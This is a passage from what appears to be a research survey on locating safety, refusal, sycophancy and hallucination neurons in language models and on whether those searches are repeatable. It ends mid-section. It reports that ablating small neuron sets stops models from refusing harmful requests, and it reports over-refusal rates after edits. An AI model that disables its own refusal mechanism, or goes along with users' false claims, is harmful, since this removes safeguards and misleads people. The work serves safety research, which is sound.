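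Ablation also stopped the model from correcting users. On 200 prompts that contained a false claim, ablating ten neurons reduced the correction rate from 51.5 per cent to zero, while doubling the activations of ten neurons raised it from 52 to 88 per cent. Liu and colleagues explain both results by proposing that the neurons make the model second-guess whatever it has just read, which is useful when the user has made a mistake and harmful when the model's own answer was right. If so, amplifying the neurons should also make the model give in more often when challenged, which would offset some of the benefit.

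A simpler explanation is that ablation makes the model more likely to begin with "Yes". That is correct when a user asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, but wrong when a user says that London is the capital of France. Liu and colleagues' examples fit this account. When challenged, the edited model replies that it is absolutely sure. When asked to confirm that London is the capital of France, it begins with "Yes, that is correct", but then adds that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris is the capital of France. A first-token measure would count this reply as agreement, although it includes the correct fact.

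*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) found a similar separation between knowledge and behaviour in attention heads. In twelve models, many of the heads that respond most strongly to false statements also respond when a user expresses a false belief. Silencing these shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy at judging facts went from 69 to 70 per cent. The heads therefore help the model to resist pressure, but it can judge facts without them. The accuracy check is uninformative for Qwen3-8B, which scored 50 per cent on true-or-false questions both before and after, no better than guessing.

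### Do attention heads detect harm for the neurons?

*From Detection to Refusal* proposes a division of labour in which some attention heads detect harm, MLP neurons transform and stabilise the signal, and other heads turn it into a refusal. It identifies these components in six models with 4 to 8 billion parameters:

- **Detection heads** come from pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a request to make a "bomb" and a request to make a "model". A head scores highly if the last token of the prompt pays more attention to the harmful word than to its replacement.
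- **Refusal heads** and **safety neurons** come from the replies. The average residual stream during a refusal, minus the average during a helpful reply, gives a refusal direction. Components score highly if they push the stream in that direction while the model writes its refusal.

The evidence that the detection heads detect harm is fairly good. On three models, they pushed towards refusal roughly three to four times as strongly on harmful prompts as on harmless prompts designed to look harmful. They pushed even less on difficult but harmless questions, so they are not simply responding to unusual or demanding input.

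To test whether the detection heads influence the refusal heads, the researchers swapped the detection heads' outputs between paired harmful and harmless prompts and measured how much the refusal heads responded. In five of the six models, inserting the harmless prompt's outputs into the harmful run closed 20 to 35 per cent of the gap between the two runs, and the reverse swap closed 39 to 71 per cent. In Llama 3 8B, the figures were only 0.7 and 18 per cent. The detection heads therefore influence the refusal heads, but much of the signal must travel by other routes, especially in Llama 3 8B.

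There is less evidence that the neurons sit between the detection heads and the refusal heads. Ablating them weakened the refusal heads' contribution much more than ablating random neurons did, so they influence those heads. But the swaps tested only the connection between the two groups of heads. Showing that the signal passes through the neurons would require changing the detection heads' outputs while holding the neurons' activations fixed. The claim that the neurons transform a signal instead of detecting harm is based partly on the architecture, since an MLP neuron can't compare token positions. The selection method also can't distinguish neurons that control the decision to refuse from neurons that help to word the refusal, because it averages over the refusal's text and would favour neurons that help to write it.

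Liu and colleagues found some independent support when they compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after instruction training. All the weight changes large enough to pass their threshold were in attention, and none involved the 50 neurons they had located. Training may therefore have changed attention so that it sends a signal to neurons that already existed. Many smaller changes could still matter together, so the comparison doesn't rule out a role for changes in the MLPs.

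### What a sound outcome measure needs

A test of safety neurons needs to distinguish a lost phrase from lost safety, which takes at least two judgements of the full reply. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) already used one score for refusal phrases and another for harmful content, on replies of up to 512 tokens. Different kinds of reply would be scored as follows:

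| Reply to a harmful request | Refusal phrase? | Harmful content? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm unable to assist with that" | Yes | No |
| A warning that the act is illegal | Depends on the list | No |
| An apology followed by instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions alone | No | Yes |
| Meaningless text | No | No |

Whether a warning counts as a refusal can depend on the phrase list used to score it. The typical reply from Liu and colleagues' edited model would count as a refusal under the list in *From Detection to Refusal*, which includes "is illegal and unethical", but as compliance under Li and colleagues' list, which has no such phrase. The list in *From Detection to Refusal* also includes "However" and "Instead", which are common in helpful answers and would inflate any count of over-refusals.

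Researchers also need to check coherence, because even with two scores they can't distinguish a warning that matches no listed phrase from meaningless text. When Liu and colleagues ablated a much larger set of neurons in Llama 3.2 3B, all 12 refused prompts flipped to "compliance", but about half the replies were degraded. Incoherence can also make a model look safer. *From Detection to Refusal* instructed its human annotator to label incoherent replies safe, on the reasonable ground that nobody could use them to cause harm.

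Harmless prompts and general tests can reveal an edit's side effects. Strengthening the circuit proposed in *From Detection to Refusal* made five of the six models refuse more harmless prompts that look harmful. The paper calls these changes marginal, which is hard to reconcile with the rise from 32 to 48 per cent in Mistral 7B. Average accuracy across models and four general tests fell by 1.7 points, but Qwen2.5 7B lost 7.7 points on a test of physical common sense. Researchers should therefore report results for each model and test, because an average can hide large drops.

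Finally, the size of an effect can depend on the judge. The same paper had a human annotator and two models assess 100 identical replies, some from the original models and some from the edited ones:

| Judge | Original, rated safe | Edited, rated safe | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 68% | 94% | 26 points |
| Claude | 70% | 96% | 26 points |
| Llama Guard | 63% | 78% | 15 points |

All three judges' ratings improved after the edit, but the improvement was much smaller for Llama Guard, the paper's main judge, than for the other two. Because there was only one human annotator and 100 replies, it isn't clear which estimate is most accurate.

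## Does repeating the search find the same neurons?

A developer who monitors or protects a set of safety neurons needs to know that the set doesn't depend on which prompts the researchers happened to use. To check, researchers repeat the search and count how many components they find again. They can change four things, and a low overlap suggests something different in each case:

| What changes | What a low overlap suggests |
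|---|---|
| The sample of prompts, from the same source | The search used too few prompts |
| The source of the prompts | The set depends on one dataset's topics or style |
| The random seed | Several sets fit equally well, and the method picks one arbitrarily |
| The wording of the prompts | The model uses different components for different phrasings |

The random seed matters only if the method has a random step, such as training a probe or a mask. Gradient × activation has none, so with the same model and prompts it gives the same ranking every time, apart from rounding errors. Rankings can overlap heavily between runs and still be wrong, as the pruning tests showed.

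### Ten datasets and four methods

Li and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* They argue that a real safety region is a property of the model, so searches with different safety datasets should find the same region. Earlier researchers had mostly checked whether changing a region affected safety without harming other abilities.

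The four methods select different units. Wei and colleagues score single weights, with gradient-based SNIP or gradient-free Wanda, and Zhao and colleagues select rows and columns of weight matrices. A third method keeps the largest 20 per cent of LoRA weights, which form small matrices that fine-tuning adds to a frozen model, and the fourth searches for a block of consecutive layers. Li and colleagues applied these methods to open models released before 2025, most with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

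They prepared ten datasets of equal size for each method: 128 prompts for single weights, 200 for rows and columns, and 2,000 for LoRA weights. For the weights and the rows and columns, one dataset came from the source in the original paper, and the other nine were samples from a single large collection, PKU-SafeRLHF. Li and colleagues divided the number of components in all ten sets by the number in at least one. They then removed the components that scored highest on ordinary instructions and measured the overlap again:

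| Method and unit | Overlap of ten sets | After removing general components |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP, single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda, single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Zhao and colleagues' selector, rows and columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| Largest LoRA weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The ranges cover several models and, for SNIP and Wanda, several cut-offs. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, SNIP's overlap was 0.29 for the top 1 per cent of weights and 0.42 for the top 9 per cent. The LoRA figures are the hardest to interpret because every search trains a new set of LoRA weights, and two training runs can spread the same change over different weights.

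Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do not reliably identify a stable safety region independent of the dataset. Whether the numbers support this conclusion depends on how much overlap we should reasonably expect.

### How low is an overlap of 0.3?

If two sets each contain a share $p$ of all components, chosen at random, their expected overlap is about

$$\frac{p}{2-p}$$

For two sets of 1 per cent, this is 0.01 / 1.99, or about 0.005. Ten random sets of that size would almost certainly have no component common to all ten. SNIP's overlap is therefore far above chance.

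An overlap can be far above chance and still be small. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compares sets of units that help to detect text from different AI systems. The 9,216 candidate units match the number of layer-output coordinates in BERT, an older language model, rather than the number of its MLP neurons. Two sets have an average overlap score of 0.073, about 24 times the 0.003 expected by chance, but two sets of equal size with that score share only 14 per cent of their members.

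Overlap across ten sets is also a much stricter measure than overlap between two. A component that each search has a 90 per cent chance of finding will appear in all ten sets only 35 per cent of the time, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. If every component in a region had that chance and the searches found nothing else, the ten sets would overlap by 0.35, but any two of them would overlap by 0.82. Most papers report overlap between two sets, so their figures are much higher than Li and colleagues' for the same stability. An overlap of 0.28 across ten sets of equal size requires an average pairwise overlap of at least 0.49.

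Li and colleagues' pairwise comparisons suggest that much of the disagreement is between the original dataset and the others. They applied Zhao and colleagues' selector to Llama 3 8B, removed the general components, and added the datasets one at a time. The overlap fell by 3.3 per cent when the last addition was another sample from PKU-SafeRLHF, and by 23.7 per cent when it was the original dataset. Every pair that included the set from the original dataset also had an overlap at least 0.10 lower than any other pair. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with other methods and models.

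If every component had the same independent chance of reappearing, the tenth dataset would have reduced this overlap by about 15 per cent, whichever dataset came last. The much smaller fall of 3.3 per cent suggests that almost every sample from PKU-SafeRLHF recovers the same core of components. The 23.7 per cent fall supports the conclusion that changing the source of the prompts matters much more than drawing another sample from the same source. This is narrower than Li and colleagues' interpretation, which is that the sets do not converge. With only one dataset from outside the collection, it is impossible to tell how much further the overlap would fall with a third or fourth source.

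### The more specific part is less stable

Removing general components lowered the overlap for every method. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Li and colleagues took the top 1 per cent of weights for safety and removed any that were also in the top 2 per cent for ordinary instructions, which lowered SNIP's overlap from 0.29 to 0.18.

If ten sets contain 100 distinct components in total and all ten share 30 of them, their overlap is 0.30. Removing general components, which the model also uses for ordinary instructions, might take away 18 of the 30 shared components and 22 of the other 70, leaving an overlap of 12 / 60, or 0.20. The overlap can fall only if the shared components are more likely than the others to be general. Many of the components that reappear most reliably must therefore be general.

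The components that remain are probably also closer to the cut-off for safety, because weights with very high safety scores often score highly on everything, so the subtraction removes them. Small changes in the data can push these borderline components in or out of the set, so subtraction makes the set less repeatable as well as more specific.

The topic of the prompts may matter too. Li and colleagues repeated the searches with datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. For SNIP and Wanda, datasets closer in meaning gave more similar sets, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. But these correlations came from only five topics, or ten pairs, and SNIP's were not statistically significant on the smaller Llama 2. For Zhao and colleagues' selector, with twelve topics, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

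None of these methods scores MLP neurons with gradients. A neuron's gradient × activation may be more repeatable than SNIP's scores for single weights, because it is a sum over thousands of weight scores, which should average out some of the noise. Li and colleagues' results can't show whether it is more repeatable.

### The layers that could not be found again

When Li and colleagues repeated the two-stage layer method, only the first stage worked. In that stage, they compared the model's internal vectors for pairs of prompts. In the early layers, the vectors for a harmless prompt and a harmful one were about as similar as those for two harmless prompts. A gap between the two similarities opened in the middle layers and later levelled off. All four models showed this pattern on all ten datasets.

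The second stage is meant to find exactly where the safety layers end. It scales the weights of a growing block of layers and counts how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. The safety layers are supposed to end where this count is highest, or lowest if the scaling weakens the layers.

The original evaluation code was unavailable, so Li and colleagues tried both a keyword search and GPT-4 as the judge. Neither reproduced the published number of refusals for Llama 2. On two other sets of questions, Llama 2 had several peaks, which did not coincide across datasets. For Phi-3, they could not find the expected low point on either new set. A poor judge is unlikely to explain this, because GPT-4 agreed closely with a human on a sample of 100 questions for each model. The results supported the predictive claim that harmful and harmless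 prompts separate in the middle layers, but not the claim about which layers control refusal.

### A probe with much higher overlap

Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, report better repeatability. Their unit is one of the two dot products that determine an MLP neuron's activation. In each layer, they train a linear probe to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones and keep the units with unusually large positive weights. They repeated the search in ten models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters:

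| What they changed | Average overlap | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seed for training the probe | 76.8% | 63.3% | 90.5% |
| The harmful dataset | 90.2% | 83.9% | 94.9% |

The units found with different datasets overlapped by more than 90 per cent in six of the ten models. Behrouzi and colleagues conclude that the units reflect harmfulness in general rather than one dataset.

These figures seem to contradict Li and colleagues' because they compare two sets at a time. If every unit had the same independent chance of reappearing, ten sets with a pairwise overlap of 76.8 per cent would have a joint overlap of about 0.25, and ten sets with a pairwise overlap of 90.2 per cent would have one of about 0.59. Both joint overlaps are within the range that Li and colleagues found before removing general components, so the two papers' results differ less than their conclusions do.

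Oddly, a new seed changed the selection more than a new set of harmful prompts did. The likely reason is that Behrouzi and colleagues kept the probe settings, apparently including the seed, fixed when they changed the dataset. Using the same seed may have raised the overlap, because when a probe has more inputs than training prompts, many combinations of weights classify the prompts equally well, and the final weights can depend partly on the random starting values. Changing both the prompts and the seed might therefore produce an overlap below 77 per cent.

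Both searches also used the same harmless prompts, all from a collection of reasoning questions. A unit that is more active on everyday requests than on reasoning questions could pass the test with either harmful dataset, even if it had nothing to do with harm. A stricter test would replace the harmless prompts too.

Behrouzi and colleagues attribute the differences between seeds to redundant units and units near the cut-off. This is plausible, but the overlap figures can't confirm it. The weights of the units that dropped out would show whether they were close to the cut-off.

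### Sampling noise in gradient-based circuits

Two groups have studied in more detail whether gradient-based methods find the same circuit when the search is repeated. Both score edges (the connections between components such as attention heads and MLPs) rather than neurons. Their tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, are also much simpler than refusal.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated a search based on integrated gradients in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They ran it on 100 bootstrap samples, each the same size as the original dataset and drawn from it at random, allowing repeats. Each sample left out about 37 per cent of the original prompts on average. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The average pairwise overlap between results was 0.561 for the bootstrap,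 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases.

These averages cover slightly different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts. For the five model–task combinations that appear in all three tests, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

Surprisingly, circuits from new datasets agreed more than circuits from resamples of the same dataset. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with the sample while the general mechanism is robust to new prompts, but a new dataset is also a new sample and should bring the same fluctuation. The tests may have differed in some other way, such as the number of distinct prompts. When the Llama models had to identify who receives an object, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66 to 69 per cent of prompts, compared with 15 to 22 per cent for circuits from new datasets.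 The figure of 0.561 is therefore a reason for caution about this procedure, not a general estimate of sampling noise.

Some of the circuits were also very small. Two seven-edge circuits that differ in one edge have an overlap of only 6 / 8, or 0.75.

Some of the variation arises because an edge matters more on some prompts than on others. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small, and the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its average. With gradient estimates, it often exceeded the average. Better estimates would therefore reduce the variation but not eliminate it.

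If a neuron's score has a standard deviation equal to its average, averaging over 128 prompts leaves a typical error of $1/\sqrt{128}$, or about 9 per cent of that average. Neurons whose true scores are within a few per cent of the cut-off will therefore move in and out of the set from one sample to the next. Using four times as many prompts would halve the error but would not remove differences between sources.

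Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average pairwise overlap is at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* treats an average below 0.7 as a warning sign. Both thresholds are conventions. Méloux and colleagues stress that instability does not prove that several different circuits are equally valid, because noise could also cause it.

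### A better path, and different wording

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes variation between samples, between wordings, and between individual prompts tested on the same circuit. It reduces variation between samples by replacing integrated gradients with conductance, which multiplies the slope at each step by the change in activation during that step instead of averaging the slopes first.

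The difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose the margin is $y^2 + 0.9z^2$, and both activations rise from 0 to 1 as the input moves. If $z$ rises steadily but $y$ rises slowly at first and quickly later (as the square of the distance travelled), the scores are:

| Measure | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of patching | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Conductance | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.90 |

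Integrated gradients ranks $z$ first, although patching $y$ has the larger effect. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks components correctly when the output is a sum of separate contributions, as in this example. A language model's later layers combine contributions in more complicated ways, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the whole model.

Tests on four older GPT-2 and Pythia models compared the circuits found from four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task. Circuits found with conductance overlapped about as much as those found with integrated gradients, or more. Circuits from both methods reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well, so the extra stability did not come from choosing irrelevant edges.

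Conductance still found different circuits for different wordings. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each subject–verb prompt in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups had almost nothing in common. This need not conflict with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases, because they did not paraphrase this task and they averaged scores over many prompts, which can give stable results even if the model uses different edges for different wordings.

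Wu and colleagues infer that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because the number of templates is unlimited. This inference is too strong, since many templates could still fall into a few groups. For refusal, the practical concern is that neurons found with direct questions may not be the ones that matter when the same request appears inside a story.

They consider the variation between individual prompts mostly harmless. The usual measure of a circuit's error divides by the full model's change in output, so the error becomes very large when that change is small. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the error is 20. If the changes are 5.0 and 5.2, the gap is the same but the error is 0.04.

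Low overlap may also matter less if the edit combines many components. *CircuitSteer* (2026) found circuits in Gemma 2 2B made of learned features, which are directions that a separate network extracts from the activations. Redrawing the example prompts gave circuits whose edges overlapped by 0.58 for sycophancy and 0.77 for toxic text. The vectors built from these circuits to change the model's behaviour had cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.90, and their effects on behaviour were also similar. The vectors average over many features, so replacing a few changes them little. This evidence comes from only two seeds.

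### What a statistical guarantee covers

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, describe their safety neurons as "statistically certified". They are a different group from the developers of the row-and-column selector. They object to probes because the weights are not unique when there are far more neurons than prompts, so they test every unit separately. Like Behrouzi and colleagues, they count each neuron's two dot products as separate units. The selection has five steps:

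1. Record each unit's value at the last token of 200 harmful prompts, 200 harmless instructions and 200 knowledge questions.
2. Keep the units with a higher average on harmful prompts than on harmless instructions.
3. Test whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.
4. Remove units whose average on knowledge questions is more than halfway from their harmless average to their harmful one.
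5. Rank the rest by the probability that a random harmful prompt gives a higher value than a random harmless one, and keep a fixed number from the top.

The test in step 3 divides the difference between the averages by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{harmful}}^2/n_{\text{harmful}} + s_{\text{harmless}}^2/n_{\text{harmless}}}}$$

Here $\mu$ is an average, $s$ a standard deviation and $n$ a number of prompts. Qwen2.5-7B has 1,060,864 units, so testing each at the 5 per cent level would accept about 53,000 by chance even if none really differed. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$th p-value is at most $0.05k/m$. Under the procedure's assumptions, on average at most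 5 per cent of the accepted units are false discoveries.

A false discovery is a unit whose average does not really differ between the two kinds of prompt. The guarantee doesn't cover whether a unit affects refusal, or whether it would pass with other datasets. The harmful prompts come from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, so a unit could pass because it responds to a difference in style between the datasets.

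A significant difference can also be small. If the averages differ by 0.3 and both standard deviations are 1, then $t$ is 3 with 200 prompts of each kind and 30 with 20,000. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that almost every neuron differs between the two kinds of prompt, so they keep a fixed number of neurons. The 5 per cent limit applies to all the units that pass the test. It is not formally guaranteed for the shortlist, although the units with the clearest differences are less likely to be there by chance.

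The causal evidence comes from a separate experiment, in which Zhao and colleagues held the shortlisted units at their average values for harmful prompts whenever a detector classified a request as harmful. With the larger of their two shortlists, the average success rate of four jailbreak methods fell from 17–43 per cent to at most 2 per cent in four models, so changing these units was enough to produce refusals. Zhao and colleagues compared the shortlisted units with units chosen by a probe, but not with random units from the same layers, so the experiment doesn't establish that the effect is specific to the shortlisted units.

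Zhao and colleagues report that the probe's units cause far more over-refusal than their own, but their results are mixed. When they applied the edits to every request in Llama 3.1 8B, the model refused 31.3 per cent of ordinary requests with the larger of their own sets, and 22.5 and 50 per cent with the two probe sets. The probe sets were also four to seven times as large, so set size may explain some of the differences.

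*Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a method with a proven guarantee of repeatability. The method runs a circuit search on many random subsamples of the prompts, records how often the search selects each component, and then includes the component, excludes it or leaves it undecided. The decisions to include or exclude are guaranteed to be the same for any dataset within a fixed number of edits of the original. This protects against accidentally including or omitting a few prompts. Replacing one safety dataset with another changes nearly all the prompts, which is likely to be far more edits than the guarantee covers.

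## If many different sets work, is the behaviour localised?

If two searches return different neurons, both may still be right, because each set may control refusal. Eswar and colleagues made models refuse by zeroing either of two lists of rows that overlapped by 3 to 6 per cent. Whether refusal still counts as localised depends on why both lists work.

### Three readings of the evidence

A small set of neurons may be responsible for refusal, and searches may disagree about which ones because their scores are noisy or their prompts too narrow. The best argument for this is that in several models, switching off less than 1 per cent of the components ended most refusals, while switching off random components did almost nothing. Low overlap between the lists from different searches doesn't rule out such a set if the lists share a core group of neurons.

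Refusal could instead be redundant, meaning that many sets of neurons can each produce it. That would explain why edits to different rows work about equally well, and why backup neurons can take over when researchers silence the strongest ones.

Another possibility is that a model refuses with the same neurons it uses to understand requests and write replies. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that most of the safety neurons they identified matter just as much for helpfulness, which fits this explanation.

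| Reading | Ablation | Overlap between searches | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One privileged set | Refusal fails without the set, and nothing replaces it | High, given accurate scores and enough varied prompts | Small |
| Redundant mechanism | Removing one set may do little, but removing all of them ends refusal | Low, although each set works | Small for each set |
| Entangled with general ability | Refusal weakens only as other abilities weaken | High at first, but lower after subtracting general components | Large, and growing with the effect on refusal |

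None of these readings completely fits the results so far. Knowledge scores often barely changed when refusals disappeared, which counts against strong entanglement. But the edits that made Llama 3.1 8B refuse more also greatly reduced its mathematical ability, and for every method Li and colleagues tested, subtracting general components lowered the overlap between searches. Different readings can also be true of different parts of the same mechanism.

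### Several sets can work without any backup

Better search methods would not always produce a unique answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examined networks small enough to check every sub-network. The networks had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many different sub-networks computed XOR perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) ran a similar exhaustive test on small groups of MLP neurons in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each question took two steps to answer. For "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz shortlisted neurons by attribution patching, measured their effects exactly, and kept 12. Yavuz then patched each of their 4,096 subsets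 with activations from the simpler question about who the main character is.

Patching all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, and patching 12 random neurons never did. In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

These alternatives were much more common when the original margin between the two answers was small. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the margin was below 4, and in 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, but simple arithmetic predicts the same pattern. Suppose that each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1 when patched. If the margin is 5, any six neurons can reverse it, so there are two separate sets that work. If the margin is 7, it takes eight, and any two sets of eight must share at least four neurons. No neuron in this example is a backup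 for another. In the real models, the combined effect of patching several neurons was also close to the sum of their individual effects.

A researcher who looks for refusal neurons on prompts that the model only just refuses should expect to find many alternative sets. Finding many sets there would not show that refusal is redundant on prompts that the model refuses by a large margin.

Yavuz also found a weakness in the usual comparison with random neurons, after testing an even smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, on choosing a country's capital from two options. Zeroing 12 selected neurons lowered the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because those values hardly varied. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for this kind of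 question, and showed no sign of carrying information about any particular city.

The equivalent check for refusal is to run a harmful prompt and replace each neuron's activation with its value from a matched harmless prompt. If zeroing the neurons ends refusal but this replacement does not, they probably provide general support rather than represent whether a request is harmful. Such a set would pass a random control and still fit the entangled reading.

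### Does low overlap mean different mechanisms?

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration that circuits with little overlap can perform the same task. The researchers searched GPT-2 for two circuits that identify who receives an object, and penalised the second search for reusing edges from the first. Each circuit had to work by itself, with every other edge set to zero. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each about 4 per cent of the total, and both scored 100 per cent. They shared 96 edges, a Jaccard overlap of 0.041, compared with about 0.02 for two random sets of the same sizes.

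Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation, and they distinguish this from backup, where a component stays mostly idle until another fails. The experiment doesn't establish that, because zeroing 96 per cent of a model's edges is far from normal operation, and a search over more than 30,000 edges might assemble a circuit that the intact model never uses.

Their two circuits also don't behave like independent copies. Removing the first circuit reduced accuracy to 46 per cent, roughly what guessing between two names would give, even though 93 per cent of the second circuit remained. Either the few shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the remaining edges interfere with the second circuit once the first is gone.

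In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence of a shared core. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, all for copying a token that appeared earlier in the text, using prompts that ranged from rare tokens to common ones. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but edges found with only one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

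They describe their searches as sampling from a class of equally valid circuits, but the shared core suggests something closer to one mechanism with interchangeable extras. Researchers could run the same test on refusal, using the rows that appear in both of Eswar and colleagues' lists.

Circuits that look different can also behave differently. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran circuit searches on GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. About half produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their edges. The circuits' behaviour agreed hardly more than by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The two most common conclusions were that the behaviour is located in early layers and that it is located in late layers.

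Some of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of different sizes. A third of them had 10 edges, while others had thousands, and a 10-edge circuit can have an overlap of at most 0.01 with a 1,000-edge one. A 10-edge circuit may also do the task badly. Mahale found that, at a fixed size, conclusions drawn from the circuits were more stable than those drawn from random sets of edges, but not stable enough for two auditors to rely on.

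Researchers can't tell from an overlap score whether two sets of neurons are redundant, share a core, or result from a poor search. To find out, they have to test each set on the prompts that produced the other, and test the shared neurons alone.

### The hallucination neurons, tested again

*H-Neurons* proposed that a very small set of MLP neurons both signals hallucination and drives over-compliance, a general tendency to go along with the user that would also explain sycophancy and some jailbreaks. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They asked each model every question ten times, kept only those it always or never answered correctly, and trained a sparse probe on the neurons' contributions.

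The ability to detect hallucinations replicated. In Gemma, the probes used between 4 and 9 of 348,160 neurons. They ranked a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one with probability 0.97 for biomedical questions, 0.81 for trivia and 0.63 for questions from web searches. Guessing would give 0.5.

A small set of neurons that predicts a behaviour is weak evidence that the behaviour is localised. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and even small random sets of neurons carried some of the signal. Selected neurons did better, especially when the sets were very small. A hallucination probe would need the same comparison with random neurons.

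The causal effect is less convincing than the detection. Switching off nine neurons in Gemma lowered its trivia accuracy by a statistically significant 2.4 points, from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent. But switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2 per cent, so only about one point is specific to the selected set. In MedGemma, switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while switching off random ones raised it by 1.8.

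If these neurons caused hallucinations, switching them off should have made the models more accurate, but accuracy fell. Doubling their activations also lowered accuracy, which looks more like a general disturbance than control over hallucination. One possible reason is that Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a nonzero probe weight, so their sets could mix neurons that predict hallucination with neurons that predict correct answers. They did not test general ability, so they can't rule out that the intervention damaged the models more broadly.

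These results come from a five-step protocol for testing claims about small sets of neurons. Most of it also applies to gradient scores:

| Step | Warning sign | Result in Gemma 3 4B | Use with gradient scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for close correlates outside the set | More than about 30 per cent of the neurons have a correlation above 0.7 with an outsider | 19 of 22 neurons | Partly: compare effects as well as activations |
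| Repeat the search on resampled data | Average overlap below 0.7 | 0.45–0.69 | Directly |
| Compare a sparse probe with a dense one | Less than half of the neurons in common | 0–25 per cent in common | Replace with a second attribution method |
| Intervene on random neurons in the same layers | No extra effect from the selected set | 2.4 points, against 1.4 for random neurons | Directly, with values from matched prompts as a further control |
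| Repeat on other datasets and models | Overlap near zero | 0–0.29 between datasets | Directly |

The correlation step needs the most adjustment. Gradient × activation doesn't require a choice between correlated neurons, as a sparse probe does, because two neurons with the same activation and gradient get the same score. A closely correlated neuron could still be a substitute, but it would not have the same effect if its output vector pointed in a different direction. The count of 19 out of 22 would also be more informative if compared with the equivalent count for randomly chosen neurons.

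Testing probes on a dataset they weren't trained on gives better evidence that the hallucination signal is widespread. The neurons selected for web questions and those selected for biomedical questions did not overlap, yet a probe trained on web questions ranked biomedical answers correctly 81 per cent of the time. Two separate sets of neurons can therefore carry much the same information, at least for prediction.

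For gradient scores, the natural replacement for the sparse-versus-dense comparison is to change the attribution method. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) did this after using gradient × activation to find neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 models. Ablating the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but ablating the English neurons clearly hurt English more in only five. The only claim that held under both resampling and a change of attribution method was that most models have some language-specific structure that a search can locate. Which language's structure could be located, and how cleanly, depended on the definition of importance.

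### Are safety and general ability separable?

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) make the most thorough case for entanglement. They studied subspaces, meaning all the combinations of a chosen group of directions, in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. To find a candidate safety subspace, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and took the directions where the weights had changed most. They repeated this with models they had trained only on safe replies.

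They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics, on harmful answers, or on a mixture that was one-fifth harmful, and ran three tests on the weights:

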